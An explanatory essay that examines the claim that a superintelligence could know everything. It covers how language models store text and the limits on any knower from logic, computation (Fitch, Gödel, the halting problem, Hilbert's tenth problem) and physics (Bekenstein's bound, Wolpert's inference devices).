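# Could a superintelligence know every fact, language and equation? The limits on what any learner can know

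## What the claim says and what it means to know something

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Popular accounts often add that it would know every fact in Wikipedia, speak every language and know every equation of physics.

Facts, languages and equations are different sorts of knowledge. Wikipedia is a finite text, so someone could in principle test a machine on every article. A language is a skill as much as a body of facts, and owning a grammar and a dictionary does not make someone a speaker. "Every equation of physics" could mean only the equations that physicists have already written down, or it could include those that nobody has found yet.

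### Who says something like it

The best-known statements close to this claim come from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strengths of the connections. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), Hinton said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion. He said the chatbot still "knows far more than you do", and inferred that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

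It is less clear how much more AI models know than a person does. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reported Hinton's view that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, with between 500 billion and a trillion connections. In an interview on OPB, the Oregon public broadcaster, Hinton said thousands of times more, and spoke of "basic common sense knowledge". He offered no measurement for either figure, and the gap between them suggests a rough impression. The model's connections also can't be compared directly with a brain's, since a brain uses some of its connections to see, walk and recognise faces. Both figures are relative to a single person, so a machine could know thousands of times more than any individual and still lack most of what humanity has written down.

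Hinton's explanation for the difference is more solid than his numbers. A person's knowledge is held in one brain and is lost when they die, and teaching passes it on slowly. A digital model can run identically on any number of machines. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes thousands of identical copies that each read different data, then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. This explains how a machine can get through far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, but not whether the pooled result keeps everything in that text.

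Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, went further in a 2024 essay on a lecture that Hinton gave at Oxford. He wrote that such systems have a growing capacity to "absorb all available information" and called what they acquire "virtual omniscience". That phrase is Gardels's own interpretation of the lecture. He does not mention languages or equations, but all available information would have to include grammars and physics textbooks.

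### Superintelligence without omniscience

The idea of an all-knowing intellect is much older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and for which "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply to him directly in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They take superintelligence to mean a system with arbitrarily large computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. They argue that even this system could not make reliable long-range predictions about chaotic systems such as the weather, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. They add that any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one.

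The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term widely known, defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a lower standard than knowing everything, because a system could outperform people and still have large gaps in its knowledge, much as a chess champion need not have memorised every recorded game.

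Some writers expect machines to come close to the limits of physics, but their arguments do not require machines to know everything. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book on the subject, bases its case on machines' speed, freedom from sleep, and ability to copy themselves and trade experiences. It estimates that existing computer hardware could run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain does. It argues that being far better than humans on one or two dimensions may be enough to give machines a decisive advantage. Evidence that a machine cannot know everything is therefore not, by itself, evidence against superintelligence or its dangers.

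### How large Wikipedia is

The Wikipedia part is the only one of the claim's three parts that has a definite size. The figures below are for the English edition and come from Wikipedia's page on its size and its *Statistics* page. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and one byte holds about one letter of English text.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7,184,429 | May 2026 |
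| Words in articles | 5,125,583,368 | 1 March 2026 |
| Characters (estimate) | about 30.6 billion | March 2026 |
| Article text | about 63 GB | 2026 |
| Articles after compression, no media | about 24 GB | October 2024 |
| Offline copy with images | about 100 GB | 2026 |

The character estimate is based on five letters and a space per word. The 63 GB figure is about twice as large, probably because it includes the markup for links, footnotes and tables.

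Pew Research Center (2026) estimated that one person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 38 years to read every English article. A machine reading 10,000 times faster would finish in about 33 hours, so reading time is no obstacle.

The nature of the text matters more than its length. Most of it is obscure, and the median article gets about one view a week. Facts that few people look up are often repeated in few other texts, and researchers call the very large stock of rarely mentioned facts the long tail. Some of the text is also doubtful. About 576,000 articles, 8 per cent of the total, carry at least one "citation needed" tag, and a machine that absorbed every sentence would also absorb the mistakes. The text also keeps growing, as editors add around 500 articles and 11 million bytes a day. English is one of 331 active editions and has a little over a tenth of all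 Wikipedia articles.

### Five things that "knowing" can mean

Whether a machine could know every fact, language and equation depends on what counts as knowing. One such fact is that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes. It boils at about 100 °C at sea level and at about 88 °C in La Paz, Bolivia, which is about 3,600 metres up.

Anyone who can look something up has **access** to it. The non-profit Kiwix makes a free app that stores a copy of Wikipedia on a phone for use offline, and advertises it as access to "the whole human knowledge". The full English copy takes around 100 GB. Kiwix says a version with complete articles but no images is about 75 per cent smaller, or roughly 25 GB, which fits on an ordinary phone. If knowing means having access, the Wikipedia part of the claim is already true of a phone with no intelligence. A chatbot also has access in this sense when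 it searches the web while answering, which engineers call retrieval.

**Storing** a fact means holding it without the document. A cook who read the article last year may still have the fact in memory, even if it comes back only when someone begins the same sentence. Researchers use a similar test for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They give it the opening of a passage like the one it learned from, and if it completes the fact correctly, the model has encoded the fact.

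**Recall** is harder. It means answering a question about the stored fact, however it is worded, without looking anything up. A cook who can finish the familiar sentence may still hesitate when a child asks whether a kettle gets as hot on a mountain as on the beach. Most people have at some point been unable to recall a name they knew.

Knowing something can also require **combining** facts. To work out whether water boils at 100 °C in La Paz, a learner must combine two facts it may have learned years apart: La Paz is high in the Andes, and water's boiling point falls with altitude. Researchers call such a question two-hop. A learner can recall each fact separately and still fail to combine them.

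Finally, a cook who **understands** the matter can say why it happens. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the surrounding air, which is lower at altitude. She can also work out things nobody has told her, such as that a pressure cooker will speed up cooking and that a bigger flame will not make boiling water hotter. Philosophers disagree about whether such answers amount to understanding or are only signs of it.

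Hinton told CBS News that a system has to understand sentences to predict the next word in them, and he offered a riddle as proof. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms need repainting and the yellow ones do not. The riddle includes the facts about the house and its paint, so a right answer is evidence of reasoning, but we can learn very little from it about how many facts the model has stored.

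It is possible to have some of these abilities without others. The phone has the whole text but understands none of it. A physicist may not remember the boiling point of water in La Paz but can work it out in a minute from the altitude, because one equation can replace an endless table of boiling points. Counting the facts she has memorized would leave out this knowledge.

### How a language model stores text

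A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next piece of a word). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Most of them are the connection strengths that Hinton counts. Before training, their values are random, so the predictions are worthless.

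In WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton described the basic problem as how to decide whether to increase or decrease the strength of each connection. The standard solution is backpropagation. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "As altitude rises, the boiling point of water falls." Given the words up to "water", the network assigns "falls" a probability of one in eight. Backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers to compute whether raising or lowering each parameter would have made "falls" more probable. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the process on other text, over trillions of words.

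Error is naturally measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Someone with no idea whether the boiling point rises or falls with altitude needs one bit to settle the question. Picking the right whole number of degrees out of 128 equally likely ones takes seven bits, because 2⁷ = 128. In general, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The model's error on a word is therefore three bits if it gave that word a probability of one in eight, one bit if it gave one in two, and almost zero if the probability was close to one. Training lowers the average error per word.

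Good prediction is also the basis of good compression. With a strong predictor, one can store only the information in a text that the predictions don't supply, then use the predictor and that information to rebuild the text exactly. This is lossless compression, as in a zip file. But a developer who releases a language model releases only the predictor. Without the stored information, the model's parameters are a lossy compression of the training text, like a JPEG of a photograph. Both keep the overall content but lose some of the detail.

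The smallest offline Wikipedia from Kiwix is also lossy. It keeps only the introduction and summary box of each article, which saves about 95 per cent of the space. By contrast, nobody chooses which details a language model keeps. A detail tends to survive to the extent that it helped predict the training text. The model can reproduce word for word a sentence that occurs in thousands of places, but a date that occurs once, in an article about a small village, may leave hardly any trace. When someone asks for that date, the model still computes a probability for every possible next word, so it can easily produce a plausible but wrong date. A false statement like this, presented as fact, is called a hallucination.

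A simple lack of space does not explain the loss. A trillion parameters, at the common size of 16 bits each, fill 2,000 GB, about thirty times the article text of English Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up well under one per cent of a training text of several trillion words, and the same parameters must also encode grammar, style, computer code and anything else that improves prediction. How many bits of fact a parameter can hold in practice has to be measured by experiment.

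### Two questions that need different evidence

The popular claim confuses what no learner could know with what present models don't know. Proofs from logic, physics and the mathematics of learning address the limits on any learner. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, so a result about Heninger and Johnson's very strong superintelligence also applies to a chatbot.

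A current model's failure is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could know. If a model cannot correctly answer whether water boils at 100 °C in La Paz, a larger model or better training may fix that within months. A success is stronger evidence, because one working system is enough to show that something is possible. Experiments in which researchers control a network's training data help distinguish the limits of current models from limits on any learner, because they can show whether a gap closes with more repetition, more parameters or a different method.

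Some gaps would remain under any method. The exact temperature at which a particular pot of water boiled in La Paz one morning in 1650 depended on the air pressure at that hour. If nobody wrote it down and it can't be worked out from surviving evidence, a more intelligent system would have no more to go on than a historian.

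## Proofs from logic and computation: truths no knower can reach

Someone could have measured the temperature of that pot in La Paz and written it down, but nobody did, so it is lost. Logicians have also found truths that no measurement or record could make known, and the simplest example takes only a few lines.

### Fitch's unknowable truth

Suppose the water boiled at 87.6 °C. Call this truth *p*, and suppose a superintelligent machine never finds it out. Then the statement "*p*, and the machine never knows *p*" is also true, but the machine cannot know it. The proof assumes that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, and that nobody can know something false.

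1. Suppose the machine does know "*p*, and the machine never knows *p*".
2. Then it knows the first half, so it knows *p*.
3. It also knows the second half. What it knows must be true, so it never knows *p*.
4. It now both knows *p* and never knows *p*, which is impossible. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, whatever the machine is like.

The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), it came from a referee's report that Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computation, wrote anonymously in 1945. In Fitch's version, "known" means known by someone at some time. If there is a truth that nobody ever knows, then there is also a truth that nobody could know. So if every truth were knowable, someone would know each truth at some time, though not necessarily the same person.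 Philosophers who hold that truth is whatever we could in principle find out have struggled with this result ever since.

The obvious reply is that the machine may still learn *p*, perhaps by reading the temperature in an old notebook that turns up. The longer statement then becomes false, so the machine isn't missing anything. The philosopher Neil Tennant built on this reply to defend the claim that every truth is knowable, restricting it to statements that someone could know without contradiction. His critics call the restriction arbitrary, and Timothy Williamson has offered a more complicated statement that he thinks gets around it. They still disagree, but neither side claims that *p* itself can't be learned.

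A historian who has read the notebook can also know the longer statement about the machine without contradiction. Fitch's argument therefore places little limit on a superintelligence. It allows for a machine with no gaps in its knowledge, though it rules out one that has gaps but could learn any truth it lacks, including truths about the gaps themselves.

### Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths

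The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in 1988 that nothing could know all truths, because no set contains them all. He borrowed the method that the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor used to prove that every set has more subsets than members.

A finite set has more subsets than members. Three objects, for example, form eight subsets, counting the empty one and the full one. For an infinite set, Cantor imagined pairing each member with a subset so that no subset is left over. Some members will belong to the subset they are paired with, and others won't. Let R be the subset of all the members that don't. If the pairing leaves out no subset, some member *r* is paired with R. If *r* belongs to R, it belongs to the subset it is paired with, so by the definition of R it doesn't belong to R. If *r* doesn't belong to R, it meets the definition and does belong. Either case is a contradiction,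 so the pairing must have left R out. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because in a table of the pairings R comes from reversing each entry on the diagonal.

Grim applied Cantor's theorem to truth. By that theorem, every set has more subsets than members. Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and pick one of them, say that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. For each subset of T, it is true either that the subset contains this truth or that it doesn't. So there is a different truth about each subset, and there are at least as many truths as subsets. But T has fewer members than subsets, so it leaves out some truths. Grim concluded that an omniscient being is impossible, since what it knew would be a set of all truths.

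Plantinga and Grim (1993) published their correspondence about this in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, agreed that there is no set of all truths but saw no reason omniscience should need one. He argued that we can say every proposition is either true or not true without first gathering the propositions into a set, and that a being could know every true proposition in the same way. Grim answered that logicians explain "every" using a set of the things it covers. He also rebuilt his argument with properties and relations instead of sets.

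Plantinga replied that the new version still assumes there is a property that plays the same role as R. He was less sure that such a property exists than that "every proposition is either true or not true". He also thought that Grim's position is self-defeating, because "no proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Grim thought it arbitrary to reject the diagonal step here when mathematicians rely on it elsewhere. Plantinga admitted that his answer had a drawback, and both men called the dispute a clash of intuitions. Lembke (2012) sides with Plantinga. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that "truth" does not pick out a proper kind of object.

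Plantinga seems to have the stronger argument, since Grim can't easily state his conclusion without breaking his own rule. Their dispute matters little for a machine, though, because any machine with a finite memory can store only finitely many statements, and arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on). People get round this limit by learning a method. A child who can add can work out any sum she is given without having memorized a list of sums. A machine might know infinitely many truths in the same way, provided that a method exists for each kind of question.

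### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some kinds of question have no such method. His result concerns computer programs, some of which eventually stop while others run forever.

It is often hard to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and every later even number in turn, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every such number is a sum of two primes, so the program runs forever if and only if he was right. An algorithm that could predict from any program's text whether the program will stop would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many others.

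Suppose such an algorithm exists, and call it H. Given the text of any program and its input, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows.

1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P stops when P's own text is its input.
3. If the verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.

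When D is given its own text, H's verdict is wrong either way. If the verdict is "stops", D loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. H was supposed never to be wrong, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers every case correctly. The proof is Cantor's diagonal argument again, with D in the role of R. David Wolpert has used a similar argument to show that no device inside a universe can answer every question about that universe, as Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* reports.

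The proof holds however fast or large H is. It applies to any superintelligence that runs on a computer, including one that rewrites its own code, because a self-rewriting program is still a program. It also covers quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though very slowly. A machine could avoid this limit only by using a physical process that no algorithm can simulate, and nobody has found one.

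But the proof still allows a weaker H that may also output "don't know". Such a program can be useful and never wrong. Given enough time, it can recognise every program that stops by running it. It can also identify many programs that never stop, but not all of them. To see why, we can change D so that it also runs forever whenever H fails to give a verdict, and give it its own text again. Either verdict would be wrong, for the same reasons as before, so an H that is never wrong gives none, and D runs forever. We have worked out something that H cannot. We could build an improved H that includes this fact, but there would be another program that the improved H could not decide.

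### Gödel's theorem, and why new axioms don't help

Kurt Gödel found the same pattern in mathematical proof five years before Turing. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, some truths of arithmetic have no proof in it. His argument used a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system", but Turing's programs give an easier way to prove the result.

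For any such system F, we can write a program G that receives the text of a program P and goes through all of F's proofs, shortest first. G stops if it finds a proof that P runs forever when given its own text, and otherwise keeps looking. Let S be the statement that G runs forever when given its own text.

If F proved S, G would eventually reach that proof and stop. A run that stops has a finite number of steps, which can all be checked by arithmetic in F, so F would also prove that G stops. F would then prove both S and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. So F doesn't prove S. G therefore never finds a proof of S and runs forever, which means that S is true.

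Quanta Magazine (2025) slightly overstates the theorem's scope by describing it as applying to any mathematical system. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a system with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its own language. Describing how a program runs requires both operations.

We could add S to the axioms, since we know it is true, but that creates a new formal system with its own list of proofs. A new program can search that list, which leads to a new unprovable statement. The same happens if we add infinitely many axioms, as long as a computer can generate them, because a computer can then also search the proofs. Declaring all the truths of arithmetic to be axioms would leave nothing out, but no algorithm could tell whether a given statement was an axiom, so nobody could check a proof.

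Gödel also concluded that F can't prove its own consistency. The argument that S is true if F is consistent is simple enough to carry out inside F, at least for the systems that mathematicians normally use. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove S, which it cannot. A machine that reasons from fixed axioms therefore can't use them to prove that they are free of contradiction.

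The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes human minds superior to machines, since we can see that S is true. But we know that S is true only if we know that F is consistent, and a machine can follow the same reasoning as well as we can. A superintelligence also doesn't have to keep to one system. It could adopt a new axiom because the axiom explains a lot or has never caused problems, as mathematicians sometimes do. It would then be relying on judgement rather than proof, and could be mistaken.

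### Undecidable equations

The halting problem also arises in equations simple enough for a schoolchild to read. In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems for the coming century. In the tenth, he asked for a process to determine "in a finite number of operations" whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (quoted in Koymans and Pagano, 2026, *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*). A polynomial equation combines whole numbers and unknowns using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is *x*² − 2*y*² = 1, which has the solution *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

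The equation *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 4 has no solution in whole numbers, even negative ones. The cube of a whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these add up to a number that leaves a remainder of 4. The equation *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42 does have a solution, but mathematicians only found one in 2019, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. A search through smaller numbers would have given no sign that a solution existed.

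In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that the process Hilbert wanted does not exist. They found a way to translate programs into equations. For example, a number *a* is a perfect square exactly when *a* − *z*² = 0 has a whole-number solution for *z*, so this equation describes the set of squares. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) states the modern form of the theorem, that every set of numbers that a program can list has an equation of this kind, usually with more unknowns.

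A program can list all the programs that stop when run on their own text. It numbers every program, runs them all in rotation a few steps at a time, and prints the number of each one that stops. So there is a single polynomial equation, containing *a* and some unknowns, that has a solution exactly when program number *a* stops on its own text. Anyone with Hilbert's process could solve the halting problem by applying it to this equation. Gödel's theorem also applies to equations. For every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is an equation that has no solution, but the system cannot prove that it has none.

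Mathematicians have since tried to find out how complicated an equation must be before this happens. *Diophantine Equations over Z* (2025) reports that algorithms exist for all equations with one unknown and for all equations of degree two (those with no term that multiplies more than two unknowns together). It also reports that no algorithm works for all equations with up to 11 unknowns and a degree of up to 1.69 × 10⁶³. *Ten Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Integers* (2026) lowers the number of unknowns to ten. A wide range of equations in between remains unexplored.

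Whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions also depends on the kind of number allowed. Koymans and Pagano proved undecidability for every infinite number system that grows out of finitely many elements by addition and multiplication. Fractions don't form such a system, and for them the question stayed open until OpenAI released a proof of undecidability in 2026. *48 Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Rationals* (Sun, 2026) builds on that proof to show that the problem is undecidable even for equations with 48 unknowns. Both results are recent preprints, and some caution is reasonable because OpenAI published hundreds of other mathematical preprints that October and within days had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For the real numbers, which include every point on a continuous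 line, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every polynomial equation.

### An undecidable question in physics

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) showed that some problems in physics are undecidable, even though most of physics uses real numbers. The spectral gap of a material made of many quantum particles is the step from its lowest possible energy to the next. In a gapped material, this step stays above some fixed positive size however large the sample is, while in a gapless one, the higher energies begin immediately above the lowest and form a continuous range. Whether a material is gapped or gapless largely determines how it behaves at low temperature.

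Cubitt and colleagues considered particles on a flat square grid, where every particle follows the same rules and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Three finite but sometimes extremely large tables of numbers (matrices) describe the whole material. Cubitt's team showed how to calculate, for any whole number *n*, tables that give the material a gap of at least 1 if a certain program stops on input *n*, and no gap if it runs forever. An algorithm that could tell gapped materials from gapless ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

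The construction stores a computation in the material's lowest-energy state, using a method Richard Feynman had suggested. The state contains every step of the computation at once, and any arrangement in which one step doesn't follow from the last has more energy. The digits of a number in the tables encode the input *n*. To give the computation enough room, Cubitt and colleagues laid it over a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each square.

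If the program stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. If it never stops, the total stays below zero. The final step joins this system to a gapless one, which has a continuous range of energies, and adds a single state with an energy of exactly zero. If the program stops, the computing part's high energy lifts the whole continuous range far above zero and leaves the zero state alone at the bottom, with a gap above it. If it never stops, the computing part's energy is below zero, so the continuous range forms the bottom and there is no gap.

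Physicists often simulate larger and larger samples of a material and extrapolate from the results. That method can fail here, because some of these materials would look gapless in every sample up to an enormous size and then suddenly develop a gap. No algorithm can calculate in general the size at which that happens. Knowing the equations exactly doesn't help, because the three tables already specify the rules completely.

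The result is less alarming for real materials because it concerns an infinite grid. Any actual sample is finite, so a computer can in principle calculate its gap, although the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and they did not know whether the effect would survive small changes to the rules. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) later extended the result to one-dimensional chains, which they had left open. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour is unstable in these chains. If the same is true more widely, the imperfections of a real material might remove it. Physicists have also proved that many particular models are gapped or gapless, and those proofs remain valid.

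### Strings that nothing can shorten

A physicist can replace an endless table of boiling points with one equation. A simple counting argument shows that few of all possible tables can be shortened this way.

There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than *n* bits. Each description can stand for only one string, so at least one string has no shorter description. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions are at least 21 bits shorter than *n* bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by that much. This holds whether the description is a zip file, a neural network or a scientific theory.

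The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some chosen programming language. Ray Solomonoff, who helped invent this measure, made it the basis of a theory of ideal learning. The first million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. No amount of intelligence will find a much shorter description of it, so a machine that keeps the record has to store practically every bit. Most human knowledge lies between these extremes. An encyclopedia has patterns that let it be compressed, but it also has names and dates that nobody could work out from the rest.

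Gregory Chaitin combined this measure with Gödel's theorem in the early 1970s. A program could search through the proofs of a formal system until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then print that string. If the axioms, rules and search instructions take up 10,000 bits and the number 20,000 takes another 15, the whole program is 10,015 bits long. If the proof it found were true, the program would have printed a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that any string has a complexity above 20,000 bits.

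Yet almost every string of 30,000 bits has a complexity above 20,000. The system can prove only a finite number of strings incompressible, because proving it for a string longer than 20,000 bits would mean proving a complexity above 20,000, which the system cannot do. Adding axioms raises this limit only by roughly the number of bits needed to write them down.

A superintelligence could show that some data have a pattern by producing a short program that generates them. If the program were longer than a certain size, it could not prove that no shorter one exists. Likewise, it might have an excellent scientific theory of a large body of data and be unable to rule out a simpler one. But it could be extremely confident without a proof. For example, if it tossed a fair coin 30,000 times, the chance that a program of 20,000 bits or less could generate the result would be negligible.

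### Does any of this affect the questions people ask?

An engineer could fairly object that undecidability concerns whole classes of questions, while people want answers to particular ones. No single yes-or-no question is undecidable in the strict sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. Turing's theorem rules out only a single program that is right about every case.

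Experience supports the engineer's view. No algorithm can check every possible program for errors, but in 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They could do this because seL4 was written with a proof in mind. Much of what people want to know about software, equations and materials can also be worked out, because people tend to build and study things they can understand.

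The objection is weaker in pure mathematics. The first problem on Hilbert's list was to settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove the hypothesis if they are consistent, and Paul Cohen later showed that, under the same condition, they can't prove it either. Nobody had designed the question to be unanswerable. A superintelligence could settle it by adopting a new axiom, but it would have to defend the axiom, and mathematicians disagree about whether the question has a true answer.

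The limits of proof appear even in small programs. Turing described simple computers, each defined by a table of rules whose size is measured in states. There are about 17 trillion such machines with five states and two symbols, and in 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of them stop when started on a blank tape. Researchers have also built a machine with fewer than 750 states, whose table would fit on a few printed pages. It stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If they are consistent, the machine runs forever, and those axioms cannot prove that it does.

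So the objection refutes any claim that these theorems would make a superintelligence useless or weak, but a single unanswerable question is still enough to disprove the claim that it would know everything. The engineer has also overlooked a practical problem. No algorithm can sort the questions that a given set of axioms will settle from those that it won't. A machine that has searched for a proof for a year without success often can't tell whether it needs another day or whether no proof exists.

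## Limits from physics: memory, measurement and prediction

Turing's proof allows a computer unlimited memory and running time. A real machine is made of matter, so physics limits how much it can store, how precisely it can measure its surroundings and how far ahead it can predict them.

### How much information matter can hold

A memory that can be in any of 2ⁿ distinguishable states holds *n* bits. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the number of states open to any object of a given size and energy. If the object fits inside a sphere of radius *R* and has a total energy *E*, the number of bits *I* that it can hold obeys

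*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), which sets the scale of quantum effects.

Bekenstein reached this limit by considering an object that falls into a black hole. The object carries in its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic states it could be in, and the black hole's surface area grows by an amount that depends on the object's size and energy. Bekenstein had already argued that this area measures the black hole's own entropy. An object that broke the limit could carry in more entropy than the black hole gained, so total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of the limit from quantum field theory.

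By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a 1 kg object has an energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If it fits within a radius of 10 cm, the formula allows it to hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The article text of English Wikipedia is 63 GB, or about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, so the object could hold at most about 5 × 10³⁰ copies.

No known memory comes near this limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could hold about 10³¹ bits, but only if all its mass were converted into extremely hot radiation. A memory that stored one bit per atom would hold about 5 × 10²⁵ bits in a kilogram of carbon, enough for a hundred trillion copies of Wikipedia.

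Even that is far more space than human knowledge would take up. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of them had spoken 16,000 words a day for 50 years, a full transcript would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ bits, and the kilogram of carbon could hold it more than 30,000 times over. Lack of space would not stop a machine from storing every fact anyone has ever written or said.

### Why no memory can describe the whole universe

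Physical detail takes much more storage than text. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and its entropy at room temperature corresponds to about 12 bits per molecule. A full record of its microscopic state at a single instant would need about 4 × 10²⁶ bits. Storing that record at one bit per atom would take about eight kilograms of carbon, eight times the mass of the water.

In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, based on the number of states its matter and energy could be in if all of it became radiation. Counting the information that gravity might hold raises the figure to about 10¹²⁰ bits. He also estimated that the universe can have carried out at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Trying every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices would take more operations than that, so a machine limited to brute force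 could not answer some questions that an algorithm could answer in principle.

No part of the universe can hold a full description of the whole, whatever its capacity. Suppose everything outside a memory could be in just two states. The universe would then have twice as many possible states as the memory. Each state of the memory would fit two possible universes, and nothing in the memory could show which was real.

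A learner could get round this if the universe had a short description, as the digits of π do. If the universe began in a simple state and followed exact laws, a short program could in principle generate its entire history. But someone would still have to run the program to learn about the present. Lloyd's figures are also his estimate of the minimum that an accurate simulation would require, so no computer inside the universe could run one up to the present.

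### Wolpert's inference devices

A real machine is part of the world it predicts, whereas Laplace imagined his all-knowing intelligence as if it were outside that world. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that being part of the world is enough to rule out complete knowledge.

An inference device, in Wolpert's sense, is anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe. It could be a computer that forecasts the weather, a scientist with a thermometer or a person with a diary. Wolpert noticed that predicting, observing and remembering all have the same mathematical form. Each device has a setup, which includes the question, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. Because the device is part of the universe, the history of the universe determines both the setup and the conclusion.

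Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of a device that must predict at 11 a.m. whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. The device infers the state of the sky if, for each such question, there is a setup with which it answers correctly in every possible history of the universe where it has that setup.

Every device has something it cannot infer, and the simplest case is its own answer. Suppose someone asks it, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because the correct answer was yes.

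Wolpert can turn this into a question about the physical world that doesn't mention the device. In some possible states of the universe at 11 a.m., the device's screen shows "yes". If the universe's laws are deterministic, each of these states develops into a definite state at noon. The device is asked whether the universe at noon will be in none of these noon states. The correct answer is yes exactly when the screen shows "no" at 11 a.m.

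Neither more computing power nor programming the correct answer into the device beforehand would help. A second machine could answer the question that the first cannot, but the two together form a larger device that also has a question it cannot answer.

Two separate devices also cannot both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice's answer is yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob's answer is no. Assume both are right. If Bob says yes, then Alice said yes, which means Bob said no. If Bob says no, then Alice said no, which means Bob said yes. Both cases are contradictions, so at least one of them must be wrong, however intelligent they are.

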